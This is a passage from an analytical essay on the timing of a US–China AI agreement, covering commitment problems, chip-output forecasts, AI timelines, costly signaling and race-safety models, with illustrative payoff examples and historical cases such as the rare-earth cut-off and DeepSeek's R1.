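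A rising country could sign an early agreement, keep building and demand better terms later. Its rival can foresee this and will probably insist on a limit that stops the build-up, such as a cap on compute. A cap that both sides can check would largely solve the commitment problem by keeping the balance of power fixed, but it is the term that a rising country most dislikes.

Limits on chips are also hard to negotiate because they affect how strong each side will be at the next negotiation. Powell describes a similar problem in disputes over territory with military value, such as the Golan Heights in 1967. In a model by Fearon that Powell discusses, a concession weakens a state in later bargaining, but the states never fight as long as small concessions cause only small changes in power. Bargaining can break down when a single concession causes a large change. By this reasoning, governments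 could trade chip exports for restraint in small steps more easily than they could agree on one large sale that might carry China past an important threshold.

Powell concedes in a later chapter, *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, that the shift the theory needs may seem implausibly large. States partly choose how strong they are, and a country that sees its position weakening can spend more to hold it. American companies already spend enough that they could offset much of China's growth in computing power. *Peaceful Uncertainty* gives another reason for caution. In its model, states must estimate how power will shift from past and present capabilities, rather than knowing it in advance. Commitment problems still cause wars, but fewer than the standard models predict. Forecasts of China's chip output differ enough to make this result relevant.

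### Preventive action against a rising country

*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) argues that most large and rapid shifts in power come from states' own military investments, rather than from economic growth not directed at a rival. An adversary can therefore respond to the investment itself. If the adversary would see the investment, the threat of preventive war deters the state from making it, and peace holds. But a state that can hide its investment may be tempted to build in secret and reveal the capability once it is finished. Its adversary knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence that the state is building anything.

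The peaceful case doesn't favour a trailing country, because peace holds only if that country gives up its build-up. Waiting to grow stronger is what its rival most wants to prevent, and a longer wait gives the rival more chances to respond. In AI, the response has so far been economic. China Books Review's *Before parity*, an essay from spring 2026, predicted that Anthropic's Mythos model would push American politics back towards stricter chip controls, to delay a Chinese equivalent. Washington tightened its rules that November.

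China could try to avoid this by hiding its progress. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington policy institute CSIS, suggests that China could disguise large computing clusters as aluminium smelters or other heavy industry, so that their electricity use would look normal. The paper predicts that China will conceal major breakthroughs until they are complete, so the United States might learn of them one or two years late. Concealment would protect the projects for a while, but if Debs and Monteiro are right, a reputation for it makes Washington more likely to act against China when China has nothing to hide.

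### A two-period example

An example with illustrative numbers shows how these risks affect the choice of date. Suppose the benefits of AI are worth 1 in each of two periods. A trailing country that signs now gets 0.30 in each period, or 0.60 in total.

If it waits, it gets 0.25 in the first period, because going without an agreement costs it 0.05. It also runs a 20% risk of getting nothing in the second period, perhaps because the leader wins the race or cripples its chip industry, or because an accident harms everyone. If it escapes all of these, it signs an agreement that gives it a new share, s. Waiting pays if

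0.25 + 0.8 × s > 0.60

The later share must therefore exceed 0.4375, which is nearly 50% more than the country could have had by signing early. Suppose the country's later share depends on a chip programme, and will be 0.45 if the programme succeeds and 0.15 if it fails. Even success would put the share only just above 0.4375, so the country has to be about 96% sure of succeeding before waiting makes sense.

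Waiting looks better if some of the inputs change. Each row below changes one of them and leaves the rest alone.

| Change to the example | Later share needed | Chance of success needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.44 | 96% |
| No risk of losing the second period | 0.35 | 67% |
| 10% risk of losing the second period | 0.39 | 80% |
| 30% risk of losing the second period | 0.50 | Waiting never pays |
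| Waiting costs nothing in the first period | 0.38 | 75% |
| Second period lasts five times as long | 0.39 | 79% |
| Early agreement gives only 0.25 per period | 0.31 | 54% |
| Success brings a share of 0.60 | 0.44 | 64% |

Poor early terms are the strongest reason for the trailing country to wait. A leading country that wants an early deal can therefore get one by improving its offer, perhaps only slightly. The trailing country should accept any offer above 0.245 per period if the chip programme has a 50% chance of success, and hold out for a little over 0.29 if the chance is 90%.

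The risk of losing the second period matters more than what the country gives up in the first, because a long second period makes the first-period loss trivial but doesn't reduce the risk. A country that faces a 20% risk needs a later share above 0.375, however long the second period lasts.

The example assumes that an early agreement fixes the shares in both periods. If the trailing country could sign for 0.30 and renegotiate after its chip programme succeeded, signing early would be better still, and the leader would offer less for the signature. The example also assumes that the country is indifferent to risk. A government that would see losing the second period as a national disaster should want even better odds before it waits.

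### Which way the compute gap is moving

China's chip industry is growing fast in absolute terms. Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to roughly $12 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). But China's bargaining position depends more on whether its output is growing faster than America's, and most forecasters think it will not grow fast enough to close the gap before 2030.

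The most detailed recent forecast is *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), published by Epoch AI, which sells neither chips nor models. It estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia about 6 million. Huawei's flagship chip has roughly a seventh of the performance of Nvidia's B300, so Huawei's total output of computing power is about 1/25 of Nvidia's. The flagship is half as powerful as a chip that Nvidia began shipping in 2022, which puts Huawei about four years behind. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to still be about four years behind in 2030.

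A steady lag in years doesn't mean that the ratio of output improves. If Nvidia's output grows by a factor of about 2.2 every year, being four years behind always means producing about 25 times less.

SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, cannot buy the lithography machines that print the densest chips, and Somala and Bye doubt that Chinese versions will be ready before 2030. Huawei plans to compensate by stacking layers of circuits, but its AI chips won't use this technique until 2030. Nvidia reportedly plans to stack its own, denser layers in 2028.

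Memory is an even tighter constraint. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor quickly enough to keep it busy. Epoch AI expects China's supply to grow quickly, cutting Nvidia's advantage in usable memory from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. But over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte grows from nearly threefold to ninefold. Together, these changes would roughly halve Nvidia's overall advantage, from about 200-fold to about 100-fold. If Huawei used only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if it smuggled in ten times as much memory as China produced in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's that year.

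Anthropic goes further and says the compute gap appears to be widening. The roadmap analysis behind its 4% figure for Huawei's 2026 output projects that the share will fall to 2% in 2027. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a Council on Foreign Relations article that argues for keeping the export controls, uses the same figures, so it is not an independent estimate. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the controls, but its percentages are close to Epoch's, and a widening gap is plausible for the next two years.

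Using 2024 figures, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expected national shares of advanced AI chips to stay about the same through 2027, with the United States at 75% and China at 15%. Its forecast beyond 2027 depends on how well the United States enforces its export controls. China might make significant numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s if enforcement is mediocre, but might have to wait until the late 2030s if enforcement is strict and also covers manufacturing equipment. The group says it worries most about losing control of AI and would prefer an international agreement to a race, but it also strongly favours enforcing the controls. These preferences could bias the forecast in different directions, so it is less likely that either explains it.

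American policy could narrow the gap sooner. In *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, Phillips-Robins and Tan (2026) put the ratio of American to Chinese compute at between 9 and 12 to 1 in April. They warned that a January rule let Chinese buyers purchase up to half as many Nvidia H200 chips as American customers bought, perhaps 2 million. CFR estimated that exporting 3 million would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

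Phillips-Robins, now at the Carnegie Endowment, advised President Biden's commerce secretary on these controls, yet the two don't argue for the largest possible gap. They would let Nvidia sell China chips that match China's own best, in quantities that keep the overall ratio at around 8 or 9 to 1. Representative John Moolenaar has proposed cutting off sales whenever the ratio falls below 10 to 1. Under either policy, Washington would respond to Chinese progress by exporting less, and China could not improve its relative position by importing chips. Beijing has in any case largely closed off imports, the quickest way to narrow the gap, by discouraging purchases of Nvidia's H200.

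China may lose more if it can no longer rent computing power abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report of a South China Morning Post story, puts China's remote access to foreign data centres at the equivalent of 1 million Nvidia H100s in 2026, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Huawei's 1.5 million chips would equal at most about 750,000 H100s, even if all were as powerful as its flagship. China therefore seems to get more computing power from renting abroad in 2026 than from a year of Huawei's production. Washington moved to restrict that renting in November.

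Sceptics of export controls are more optimistic about China. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, by SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells research on the chip industry, conservatively estimates that SMIC's advanced production will grow from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 80,000 in 2027. If all of that went to Huawei's AI processors, SMIC could make tens of millions of processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the calculating) a year. But the dies are little use for AI without memory, which Epoch considers the main bottleneck, and SMIC's customers also want chips for other products.

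Others argue that the controls have sped up China's progress. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* reports that Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, leads a network of more than 2,000 companies that aims for over 70% self-sufficiency across the semiconductor industry by 2028. Ren has an incentive to sound confident, both to the Chinese leadership and to foreign governments that hope the controls will work. Rasser, an expert quoted in the same article, responds that the timeline "is not credible for leading-edge semiconductors". Both claims can be partly right, because China could meet a 70% target mostly with older types of chip and still be short of the ones that AI needs.

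The sceptics' case is strongest for the 2030s, when Chinese lithography machines and memory plants will have had time to mature. None of these forecasts gives good reason to expect parity in compute before then. They could still be badly wrong, since even past production is hard to measure. Phillips-Robins and Tan note that the Trump administration thought Huawei could make 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while SemiAnalysis put the number at about 800,000.

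### Whether the capability lag will follow

A widening compute gap does not necessarily lengthen the capability lag, because a trailing country can still concentrate its compute on a few models. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that a shortage of compute mainly limits how many experiments the country can run, how many developers it can support and how many AI systems it can put to work across its economy. RAND also predicted that China would match American models during 2025, which was too optimistic if the seven-month lag estimated in 2026 is right.

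A trailing country can greatly narrow the gap between its leading AI project and its rival's by concentrating its compute. The AI Futures Project imagined China putting 10% of the world's AI compute into a single national project while the leading American company had 15–20%. That company would have at most twice the Chinese project's compute, even though the United States had five times as much as China overall. CSIS likewise argues that China needs enough compute in one place, rather than as much total compute as the United States. It thought China could already assemble clusters of 100,000 chips, as large as those used for the biggest American training runs at the time. But it expects this approach to fail eventually, because a frontier model may need millions of chips by 2030.

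The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold advantage in compute with a lead of one to two years, so China is doing better than its compute would suggest. If that were due only to distillation and export loopholes, the United States could lengthen China's lag by stopping both. But Kyle Chan argued in written testimony to a congressional committee that distillation improves models only to a limited extent and that Chinese laboratories have made innovations of their own.

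If terms depend mainly on how good each side's models are, China may be in a relatively strong position now and should negotiate soon. Its lag is short, but larger training runs and tighter controls could lengthen it over the next few years. If terms depend mainly on how many chips each side can make, China's position may not improve until the 2030s. In either case, it doesn't have much reason to wait just two or three years, unless it expects a breakthrough that outsiders have missed.

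Some people in the Chinese industry expect to do better. Yao Shunyu, who left OpenAI and became Tencent's AI scientist, thinks a Chinese company could lead the world in AI within three to five years, helped by China's plentiful electricity, according to Digital Watch's *AI gap reflects China’s growing technological ambitions*. But he also considers access to advanced lithography a main bottleneck. China has a working prototype of the most advanced type of lithography machine, but it had not produced a functioning chip when the article was published.

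### How much time is left

Waiting until the 2030s makes sense only if the AI race is still undecided then. Anthropic expects transformative AI by 2028. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), all the AI Futures Project's forecasters thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless governments or companies deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If these forecasts are right, the decisive period will be over before Huawei's stacked chips go on sale.

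Other forecasters expect a much longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026), a discussion hosted by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation and about a 20% chance that AI would advance explosively past human experts before 2029. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reported a median expert date of 2050 for AI that outperforms strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming such AI arrives this century. The institute polled its panel in April and May, before the autumn's run of mathematical results, so the panelists might give earlier dates now.

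Timelines matter in the two-period example because they affect the risk of losing the second period. Suppose a trailing country has to wait five years for its chip industry to mature, and each year there is some chance that the leader gets decisive AI first. If that chance is 5% a year, the risk over five years is 23%, and the country needs a later share above 0.45 to justify waiting. At 10% a year, the risk is 41% and the share must be above 0.59. At 20%, the risk is 67% and no share is large enough.

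The AI Futures Project says that China will be in a strong position if the decisive advances don't come until the 2030s. A Chinese government that believed Erdil's median forecast could reasonably wait to seek an agreement, but it would have to accept the one-in-five chance he gives of an explosive advance before 2029, while China was still far behind in compute.

Short timelines also make the leading country harder to persuade. If the United States believes it is a year from winning the AI race, it has little reason to sign an agreement on equal terms unless it thinks the danger is serious. An early agreement may therefore be most valuable to China when the United States is least interested in offering one.

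### Whether Beijing should wait for parity

China Books Review argues that Beijing will wait. It compares China's position with that of the Soviet Union in the nuclear age and concludes that credible talks on governance and control will be impossible until Beijing has comparable capabilities. It advises Washington to establish some norms before then. One would require a pause whenever a new model passes a defined capability threshold, so that others can strengthen their defences. China would have to promise the same restraint if it ever took the lead. The United States could also let important Chinese companies use Mythos, under close supervision, to find weaknesses in their own software.

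Events since then have only partly supported this argument. China had parity in neither capability nor compute when it entered a standing dialogue with the United States in September 2026 and agreed to some principles on military AI in November. But it has accepted no limit on its AI development, and the argument is mainly about agreements that set such limits. Parity in capability could also come much sooner than parity in compute. The essay cites Anthropic's founder, who believes Chinese developers could reproduce Mythos's abilities within six to twelve months, though by then American laboratories would probably have something better.

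Astral Codex Ten describes a Chinese "fast follow" strategy with an even longer wait. China would take about ten years to catch up in chip production, accept models one or two years behind America's in the meantime, and try to win by using AI more widely in factories, robots and weapons. Much of this account comes from private conversations, so it is weak evidence of official policy, though it fits Beijing's refusal to depend on American chips. The strategy makes sense if AI resembles earlier industrial technologies, where a country can start late and still do well. But if AI can rapidly improve itself, a lag of a year or two might be decisive. Astral Codex Ten interprets China's calm about the lag as a sign that its leaders don't expect rapid self-improvement.

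According to CSIS, one concentrated project might be enough to make China a serious competitor. If so, Beijing has less reason to wait for full parity before seeking an agreement. Such a project could strengthen its bargaining position within a year or two, but Beijing would have to decide when to reveal it.

The clearest published argument for acting early, a student essay from China Focus, depends little on who is ahead. It points out that perhaps two dozen organisations in the two countries control frontier AI, and that most have close ties to their governments. A rule agreed now would bind them, but waiting five years might be too late, because by then companies could have built international networks as hard to regulate as the supply chains that survived a decade of tariffs, and many more people could be running capable open models. The argument is for modest measures such as shared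 tests and a hotline, which a trailing country can accept without giving up its chip programme. A cap on compute would be harder to accept, because China would be giving up the growth that it hopes will win it better terms.

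## Bargaining before and after a capability is shown

The Chinese government knows more than Washington does about how many chips China has, what its unreleased models can do and how long it would hold out without a deal. Political scientists call this private information. Some of it comes out over time, so it matters when China seeks a deal.

### Why states hide or exaggerate their strength

Two sides that both feel sure of winning may find no terms they would both accept. Fearon thinks this disagreement needs explaining, because two rational governments with the same information should reach the same estimate of their odds. If their estimates differ, each must know something the other doesn't. They could pool what they know, agree on the odds and avoid the damage of a fight. But each also wants good terms, which gives it a reason to mislead the other.

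A government may exaggerate its strength to win concessions or discourage later challenges, or hide it if the truth would help a rival prepare. A country that is behind in AI has both motives, because appearing strong gets it better terms but may also lead its rival to impose chip controls or attempt sabotage.

Talk alone does little to correct a mistake. In Fearon's model, one state can announce what it would fight over before the other decides how much to demand. If the announcement carries no penalty, the first state will make whichever announcement leads to the smallest demand, whether or not it is willing to fight. The other state therefore learns nothing and demands what it would have demanded anyway. German leaders reasoned this way in July 1914. On 18 July, Germany's foreign secretary predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". On 21 July, Russia's foreign minister warned them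 that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia, but the warning had little effect.

Japan before its 1904 war with Russia more closely resembles a trailing side whose rival underrates it. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while Japan's chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and it knew how much a decade of reform had improved its own army. It offered compromises repeatedly in 1903, but the Tsar's government saw no need to make real concessions to a weaker country. Japan could not easily correct Russia's underestimate. The Russians would have dismissed a boast, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work. China would face a similar difficulty with a secret computing cluster, because proving that it exists could also reveal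 its location to Washington.

### What makes a signal believable

A government can make its message more believable by taking on a burden or risk to send it. According to Fearon, this has to be something that a weaker or less determined state might not want to bear. Examples are building weapons, mobilising troops and making public threats that would embarrass leaders at home if they backed down. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* calls the result separation, meaning that a determined state does something that a less determined one probably would not.

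Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguishes two ways a government can signal its interests. It sinks costs when it spends money in advance, and it ties its hands when it creates a penalty that it will suffer only if it fails to follow through. The political scientist Slantchev argues that military actions do both. A large AI project might too, because the money spent on a data centre is gone whatever happens later, and a leader who has publicly promised to match the United States would lose face by accepting second place.

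Spending is better evidence of determination than of capability, since a government can spend heavily on a cluster that never works properly. A model that outsiders can test is much better evidence of capability, because a country without the capability cannot release such a model, however much it spends. But testing even an excellent model gives outsiders little information about how many chips its developer has left for the next one.

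Costly signals can also increase the danger. Fearon notes that a state may run a real risk of war to show that it would fight, and that a rising state may even seek a war to prove that it is stronger than others think. A country behind in AI could make a similar mistake by rushing out a poorly tested model to impress its rival.

### An offer to a rival of unknown strength

An example with illustrative numbers shows who gains from the leader's uncertainty. Suppose an agreement is worth 1 in total and the leader makes the trailing side a single offer. The trailing side may be strong or weak, and only its own government knows which. A strong one expects 0.45 from racing, so it refuses any smaller share, while a weak one refuses anything below 0.15. If a strong trailing side refuses the offer and the two sides race, the leader gets 0.35.

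The leader can play safe by offering 0.45. The trailing side accepts whether it is strong or weak, and the leader keeps 0.55. Or the leader can gamble by offering 0.15. A weak side accepts, which leaves the leader with 0.85, but a strong side refuses and the leader gets only 0.35. If the leader thinks there is a probability q that the trailing side is strong, the gamble is worth

0.85 × (1 − q) + 0.35 × q = 0.85 − 0.5 × q

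This is less than 0.55 when q is above 60%, so the leader makes the generous offer only if it thinks strength is at least 60% likely.

| Leader's estimate that the trailing side is strong | Value to the leader of offering 0.15 | Value to the leader of offering 0.45 | Offer it makes | Chance of a race, by its own estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 20% |
| 40% | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 40% |
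| 55% | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 55% |
| 65% | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.45 | None |
| 80% | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.45 | None |

A weak trailing side should sign an agreement before the leader learns that it is weak, because it does best while the leader overrates it. If the leader thinks there is a 65% chance that the trailing side is strong, a weak side gets 0.45, three times what it would get if the leader knew the truth.

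When the trailing side is strong but the leader doubts it, the leader offers only 0.15. The trailing side refuses and races, which wastes 0.20 that the two sides could have shared. A convincing demonstration would prevent this waste, but the trailing side gains only if it also has enough bargaining power to claim part of the 0.20. If the leader still makes a single offer, it will offer 0.45, the same amount the trailing side would get by racing, and keep the whole 0.20. If they split the 0.20 equally, the trailing side gets 0.55.

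A half-convincing demonstration may achieve nothing. If it raises the leader's estimate from 20% to 55%, the offer is still 0.15.

In the same example, spending money is not enough to signal strength. If the two sides split the saving equally, a strong side would pay up to 0.10 for a demonstration that worked, but a weak side would pay up to 0.40 to fake one, because it would get 0.55 instead of 0.15. A demonstration that costs both the same is therefore more attractive to the weak side. To be a good signal, it has to be far harder for a weak side to carry out.

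A leader that sees more danger in a race needs less proof of its rival's strength before it makes the generous offer. If racing a strong rival left the leader with 0.15 instead of 0.35, the threshold for making that offer would fall from 60% to 43%.

American officials may overrate China if they judge it by its models, or underrate it if they rely on low estimates of its chip output, such as the Trump administration's for Huawei in 2025.

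### Agreeing before anyone knows

In the example above, only the trailing side knows how strong it is. Uncertainty can make agreement easier when neither side knows how it will fare.

In *Political leadership and regime formation* (1991), Oran Young, a scholar of international institutions, uses the idea of a veil of uncertainty, which comes from a 1985 book by Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan. He contrasts it with the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose rules without knowing the role they will have in society. Behind a veil of uncertainty, people know who they are but find it hard to predict how a rule will affect them over time. A government that might end up on either side of a rule has a reason to make it fair.

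Young (1989), in *The politics of international regime formation*, calls creating international rules institutional bargaining. Levy, Young and Zürn (1995), in *The Study of International Regimes*, describe it as an effort to reach consensus with imperfect information about the possible payoffs. They think it involves finding new joint gains as well as dividing known ones.

In the earlier $100 race, for instance, the side with an 80% chance of winning refuses an equal split. If nobody yet knew which side had the better odds, both would accept the split.

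The veil can also help a leader and a trailing side. Suppose, in the earlier example, that the trailing side is still building its chip industry and is equally likely to turn out strong or weak. If the two sides wait and only the trailing side learns the result, the leader will gamble on an offer of 0.15. On average, the leader will then get 0.60 and the trailing side 0.30. If they sign before either knows the result, they could agree on 0.65 for the leader and 0.35 for the trailing side, which is better for both. But if the trailing side then turned out strong, it would be tempted to leave the agreement, because it could get 0.45 by racing.

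Finus and Pintassilgo (2010), in *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty*, test the idea in a model of pollution treaties. Countries decide whether to join, then how much to cut. When nobody knows which countries will benefit most from the cuts, three join. When everybody knows and there are at least four countries, only the two with the most to gain join, and total payoffs are lower.

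Side payments can reverse this result. If members can compensate one another, knowledge no longer shrinks the group, and with ten or more countries it raises total payoffs. Knowledge also helps when countries are unsure of the size of the total benefit rather than who will get it. When they are unsure whose costs will be highest and cannot compensate one another, they do best by joining first and setting their cuts once they know.

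Finus and Pintassilgo mainly study countries that stay out of an agreement and enjoy cleaner air that others pay for, which differs from a race between two rivals. They also assume that all countries know equally much. Their results suggest that the veil of uncertainty matters most when governments have nothing to trade, whereas China and the United States have plenty to offer each other.

On some subjects, countries can also tell in advance who would benefit from a rule. The United States knows it has most of the compute, so it can predict which side a compute limit would favour. It is much harder to predict which country will suffer the first serious AI accident, or whose models criminals will steal. Rules on warning each other and preventing misuse should therefore be easier to agree early, and the 2026 talks have concentrated on such subjects.

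### What a request for talks reveals

A weak side that wants early talks has to be careful how it asks. Suppose the leader starts out 70% sure that its rival is strong, which is enough for the generous offer. It also believes that a weak rival would always ask for early talks and a strong one would ask only half the time. When the request arrives, the leader should cut its estimate to

(0.7 × 0.5) / (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1) = 54%

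This is below 60%, so the offer drops from 0.45 to 0.15. By asking, the weak side has lost the advantage it hoped to use. A strong side that sincerely wants an agreement, perhaps because it fears an accident, faces the same suspicion.

Fearon describes a related worry about reputation. If a government makes a deal in one dispute, other states may conclude that it has a lot to lose from confrontation and press it harder elsewhere, so the government may choose a damaging fight instead.

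A request for talks reveals less weakness if a strong country would have made it too. A government can raise the subject at an already planned summit or shortly after an accident that alarmed everyone. It can also wait for its rival to ask. In September 2026 the United States, the stronger side, proposed the incident channel, so China could join without seeming desperate. Inspections or spying can still expose weakness later, as when American negotiators read decrypted Japanese instructions in 1921.

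### When information is worth waiting for

A side gains from waiting for information only if the information could change its decision. Suppose a trailing side has an even chance of turning out strong or weak. The leader offers it 0.30 and keeps the offer open. If the trailing side waits and turns out strong, it refuses and gets 0.45 by racing. If it turns out weak, it accepts the 0.30. Waiting is worth 0.375 on average, compared with 0.30 for signing at once.

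The information would be worthless to the trailing side if the offer were 0.50, which it would accept regardless, or 0.10, which it would refuse regardless. The information would also be worthless if the leader learned it at the same time and adjusted its offer, because the trailing side would then get 0.45 if strong and 0.15 if weak, which averages 0.30 again.

A government considering delay should therefore work out in advance which result would lead it to sign and which would lead it to refuse. A test of China's advanced lithography machine would be worth waiting for if success would persuade Beijing to reject a compute cap it would otherwise accept. If Beijing would reject the cap anyway, the test should not affect when it negotiates.

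The leader benefits most from information when it is close to changing its offer. In the earlier example, learning the truth is worth 0.12 to a leader that puts the chance that its rival is strong at 60%, but only 0.04 to one that puts it at 20%. A leader that feels sure its rival is weak has little reason to wait for a demonstration, or to agree to inspections to get one.

### Uncertainty and danger in a technology race

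What each side knows also affects how carefully it develops the technology if there is no agreement. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, model two states competing to deploy a powerful and dangerous technology. Each has a given capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a state down, so its performance is its capability minus s. The winner deploys the technology, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that harms both sides equally.

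A race's decisiveness is how much a small edge in performance improves a state's chance of winning. Its enmity is how much a state loses if its rival deploys the technology successfully. More enmity makes both sides less careful, and more decisiveness usually does too.

Emery-Xu and colleagues compare three situations: neither state knows even its own capability, each knows only its own, or each knows both. The first is always at least as safe as the second, because a state that cannot tell whether cutting corners would help is reluctant to do it. In the second, the weaker a state is, the more risks it takes.

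Full knowledge of each other's capabilities affects rivals in two opposite ways. If they discover they are far apart, they relax, because the laggard has little hope of winning and the leader has little to fear. If they discover they are close, they cut corners to get ahead. Openness is safer than secrecy in a less decisive race, where the first effect is stronger, but more dangerous in a highly decisive race with a lot of enmity.

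Disaster can be very likely when rivals are close in capability. When the slightest edge guarantees victory and both sides know everything, the leader sets its safety level at the capability gap divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If enmity is 0.9 and the gap is 0.45, the chance of disaster is 50%. With the same enmity and a gap of 0.09, it is 90%.

Emery-Xu and colleagues match these results to four historical cases.

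| What the sides knew | Small gap with the leader | Large gap with the leader |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each side's strength was secret | South Africa's nuclear programme: low risk | US–Soviet missile race: high risk |
| Each side's strength was public | Space race: high risk | Non-Proliferation Treaty: low risk |

The missile race shows how a bluff can fail. In October 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". He apparently hoped the Americans would give up the race, but they believed they were behind and built faster. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. By 1965 the United States had over 1,000.

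The Soviet Union showed a real achievement in the space race, but doing so also increased competition. After it launched Sputnik in October 1957, President Eisenhower gave new priority to a satellite programme he had neglected, and an American satellite followed within four months. South Africa hid its nuclear programme. It assembled its first weapon in 1979 and had built five more by 1990. The United States was suspicious enough to stop selling it nuclear fuel, but no rival started a race in response.

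One case for each situation is a weak test, and other factors may explain the outcomes. The model also leaves out agreements and does not let states choose what to reveal. Still, it suggests that a trailing side takes a risk by showing that it has nearly caught up. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a related model, finds that a laggard that is not very capable holds back from using a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader, which suggests that the risk is lower with such a laggard.

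Emery-Xu and colleagues also argue that races become more decisive as a technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American government could forecast how long the work would take, and it spent heavily to finish first. If AI follows the same pattern, it is safer for each side to be open about its strength early in the race than near the end.

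*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) presents conflicting views on whether a long period of uncertainty is more dangerous than a fast race. Sarah Kreps thinks the worst danger is a long period in which governments know that transformative AI is coming but cannot tell how close their rivals are. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union stumbled through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. AI is harder to observe than nuclear forces because much of the progress is in private code, data and computing clusters. Kreps would prefer faster development, with enough published test results and information about compute for each government to follow the other's progress.

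Miles Brundage replies that speed itself is the danger. Companies that once held back a model for many months now often give outside testers only days or weeks, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have policies that let them relax their safeguards if competitors do. Brundage expected AI to do nearly every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027.

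Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. Many forecasters now expect it much sooner, which would shorten the ambiguous period. But the argument also depends on openness, and the leading laboratories have begun to withhold their best models. Kreps concedes that openness is hard to get, because a state that reveals its progress while its rival hides may put itself at a disadvantage. And if Emery-Xu and colleagues are right, two close rivals near the end of a decisive race might behave worse if they could see each other's progress clearly. The case for openness is therefore strongest early on.

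Better information would also leave the commitment problem unsolved. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies both of Fearon's explanations to AI and describes the commitment problem as the greater risk.

### Rare earths and DeepSeek

China gave the United States two demonstrations of strength in 2025, and Washington reacted to them differently.

In April, during a tariff dispute, China began requiring licences to export several rare earths and the magnets that contain them. Shipments stopped worldwide, and even a short interruption threatened American car production. The signal was convincing because it cost Chinese exporters sales and because only a country that dominated the magnet trade could have sent it.

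The United States made concessions after the magnet cut-off. A contributor to ChinaFile's September 2025 discussion argues that the cut-off persuaded Washington that China had all the leverage. Washington then let Nvidia sell its H20 chip to China, suggested that it might allow a better one, and held back a $400 million arms package for Taiwan. The contributor thinks Washington overestimated China's strength, so the demonstration may have achieved more than China's actual position justified. Another contributor says that the fear of losing licences made the administration less willing to expand chip controls. Nvidia's chief executive also had influence with Trump, so it is hard to know how much the cut-off achieved on its own.

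A second round began at the end of September, when Washington extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms. On 9 October China widened its rare-earth controls to cover some foreign-made goods that contain Chinese material, and Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff. Three weeks later Trump and Xi agreed a one-year truce in South Korea. China suspended its October controls. The United States suspended the ownership rule and halved a 20% tariff it had linked to the fentanyl trade, but kept its ban on selling China Nvidia's best chips.

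The rare-earth controls brought concessions, but except on Taiwan, these mostly reversed measures that Washington had adopted within the previous year. The United States also moved to reduce its dependence. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to buy a stake in MP Materials, the main American rare-earth miner.

The other demonstration came from a company rather than the government. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1, and published its weights. The following week, Nvidia's shares fell 17% in one day, and Trump called the release a "wake-up call". Anyone could test R1, so Americans had little reason to doubt what it could do. They argued instead about how many chips DeepSeek had used and how it had obtained them.

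Washington's first major response was to tighten its controls in April by stopping sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules. R1 strengthened the case for this step, though some officials had wanted tighter limits before it appeared. R1 may also have later strengthened the case for loosening the controls. By the time the administration allowed H20 sales again that summer, senior officials had begun to question whether the controls worked, and a strong Chinese model was an obvious reason to doubt them. Neither response limited American AI development, and the two governments did not agree to resume AI safety talks until May 2026.

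Washington banned the H20 chip about three months after R1 appeared and allowed it again about three months after China cut off magnets. R1 showed that a Chinese rival was close behind but still relied on American chips, which Washington could withhold. The magnet cut-off showed that China could do harm that Washington could not quickly prevent. Two overlapping cases are suggestive at best, but they fit the logic of bargaining, in which a demonstration is more likely to bring concessions if the other side cannot easily take away the strength behind it.

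By that standard, a leading Chinese model trained entirely on Chinese chips would strengthen Beijing's bargaining position more than R1 did. DeepSeek's move to Huawei's chips in April 2026 was a step towards such a model, but Huawei makes few chips, which limits how much compute the model could use.

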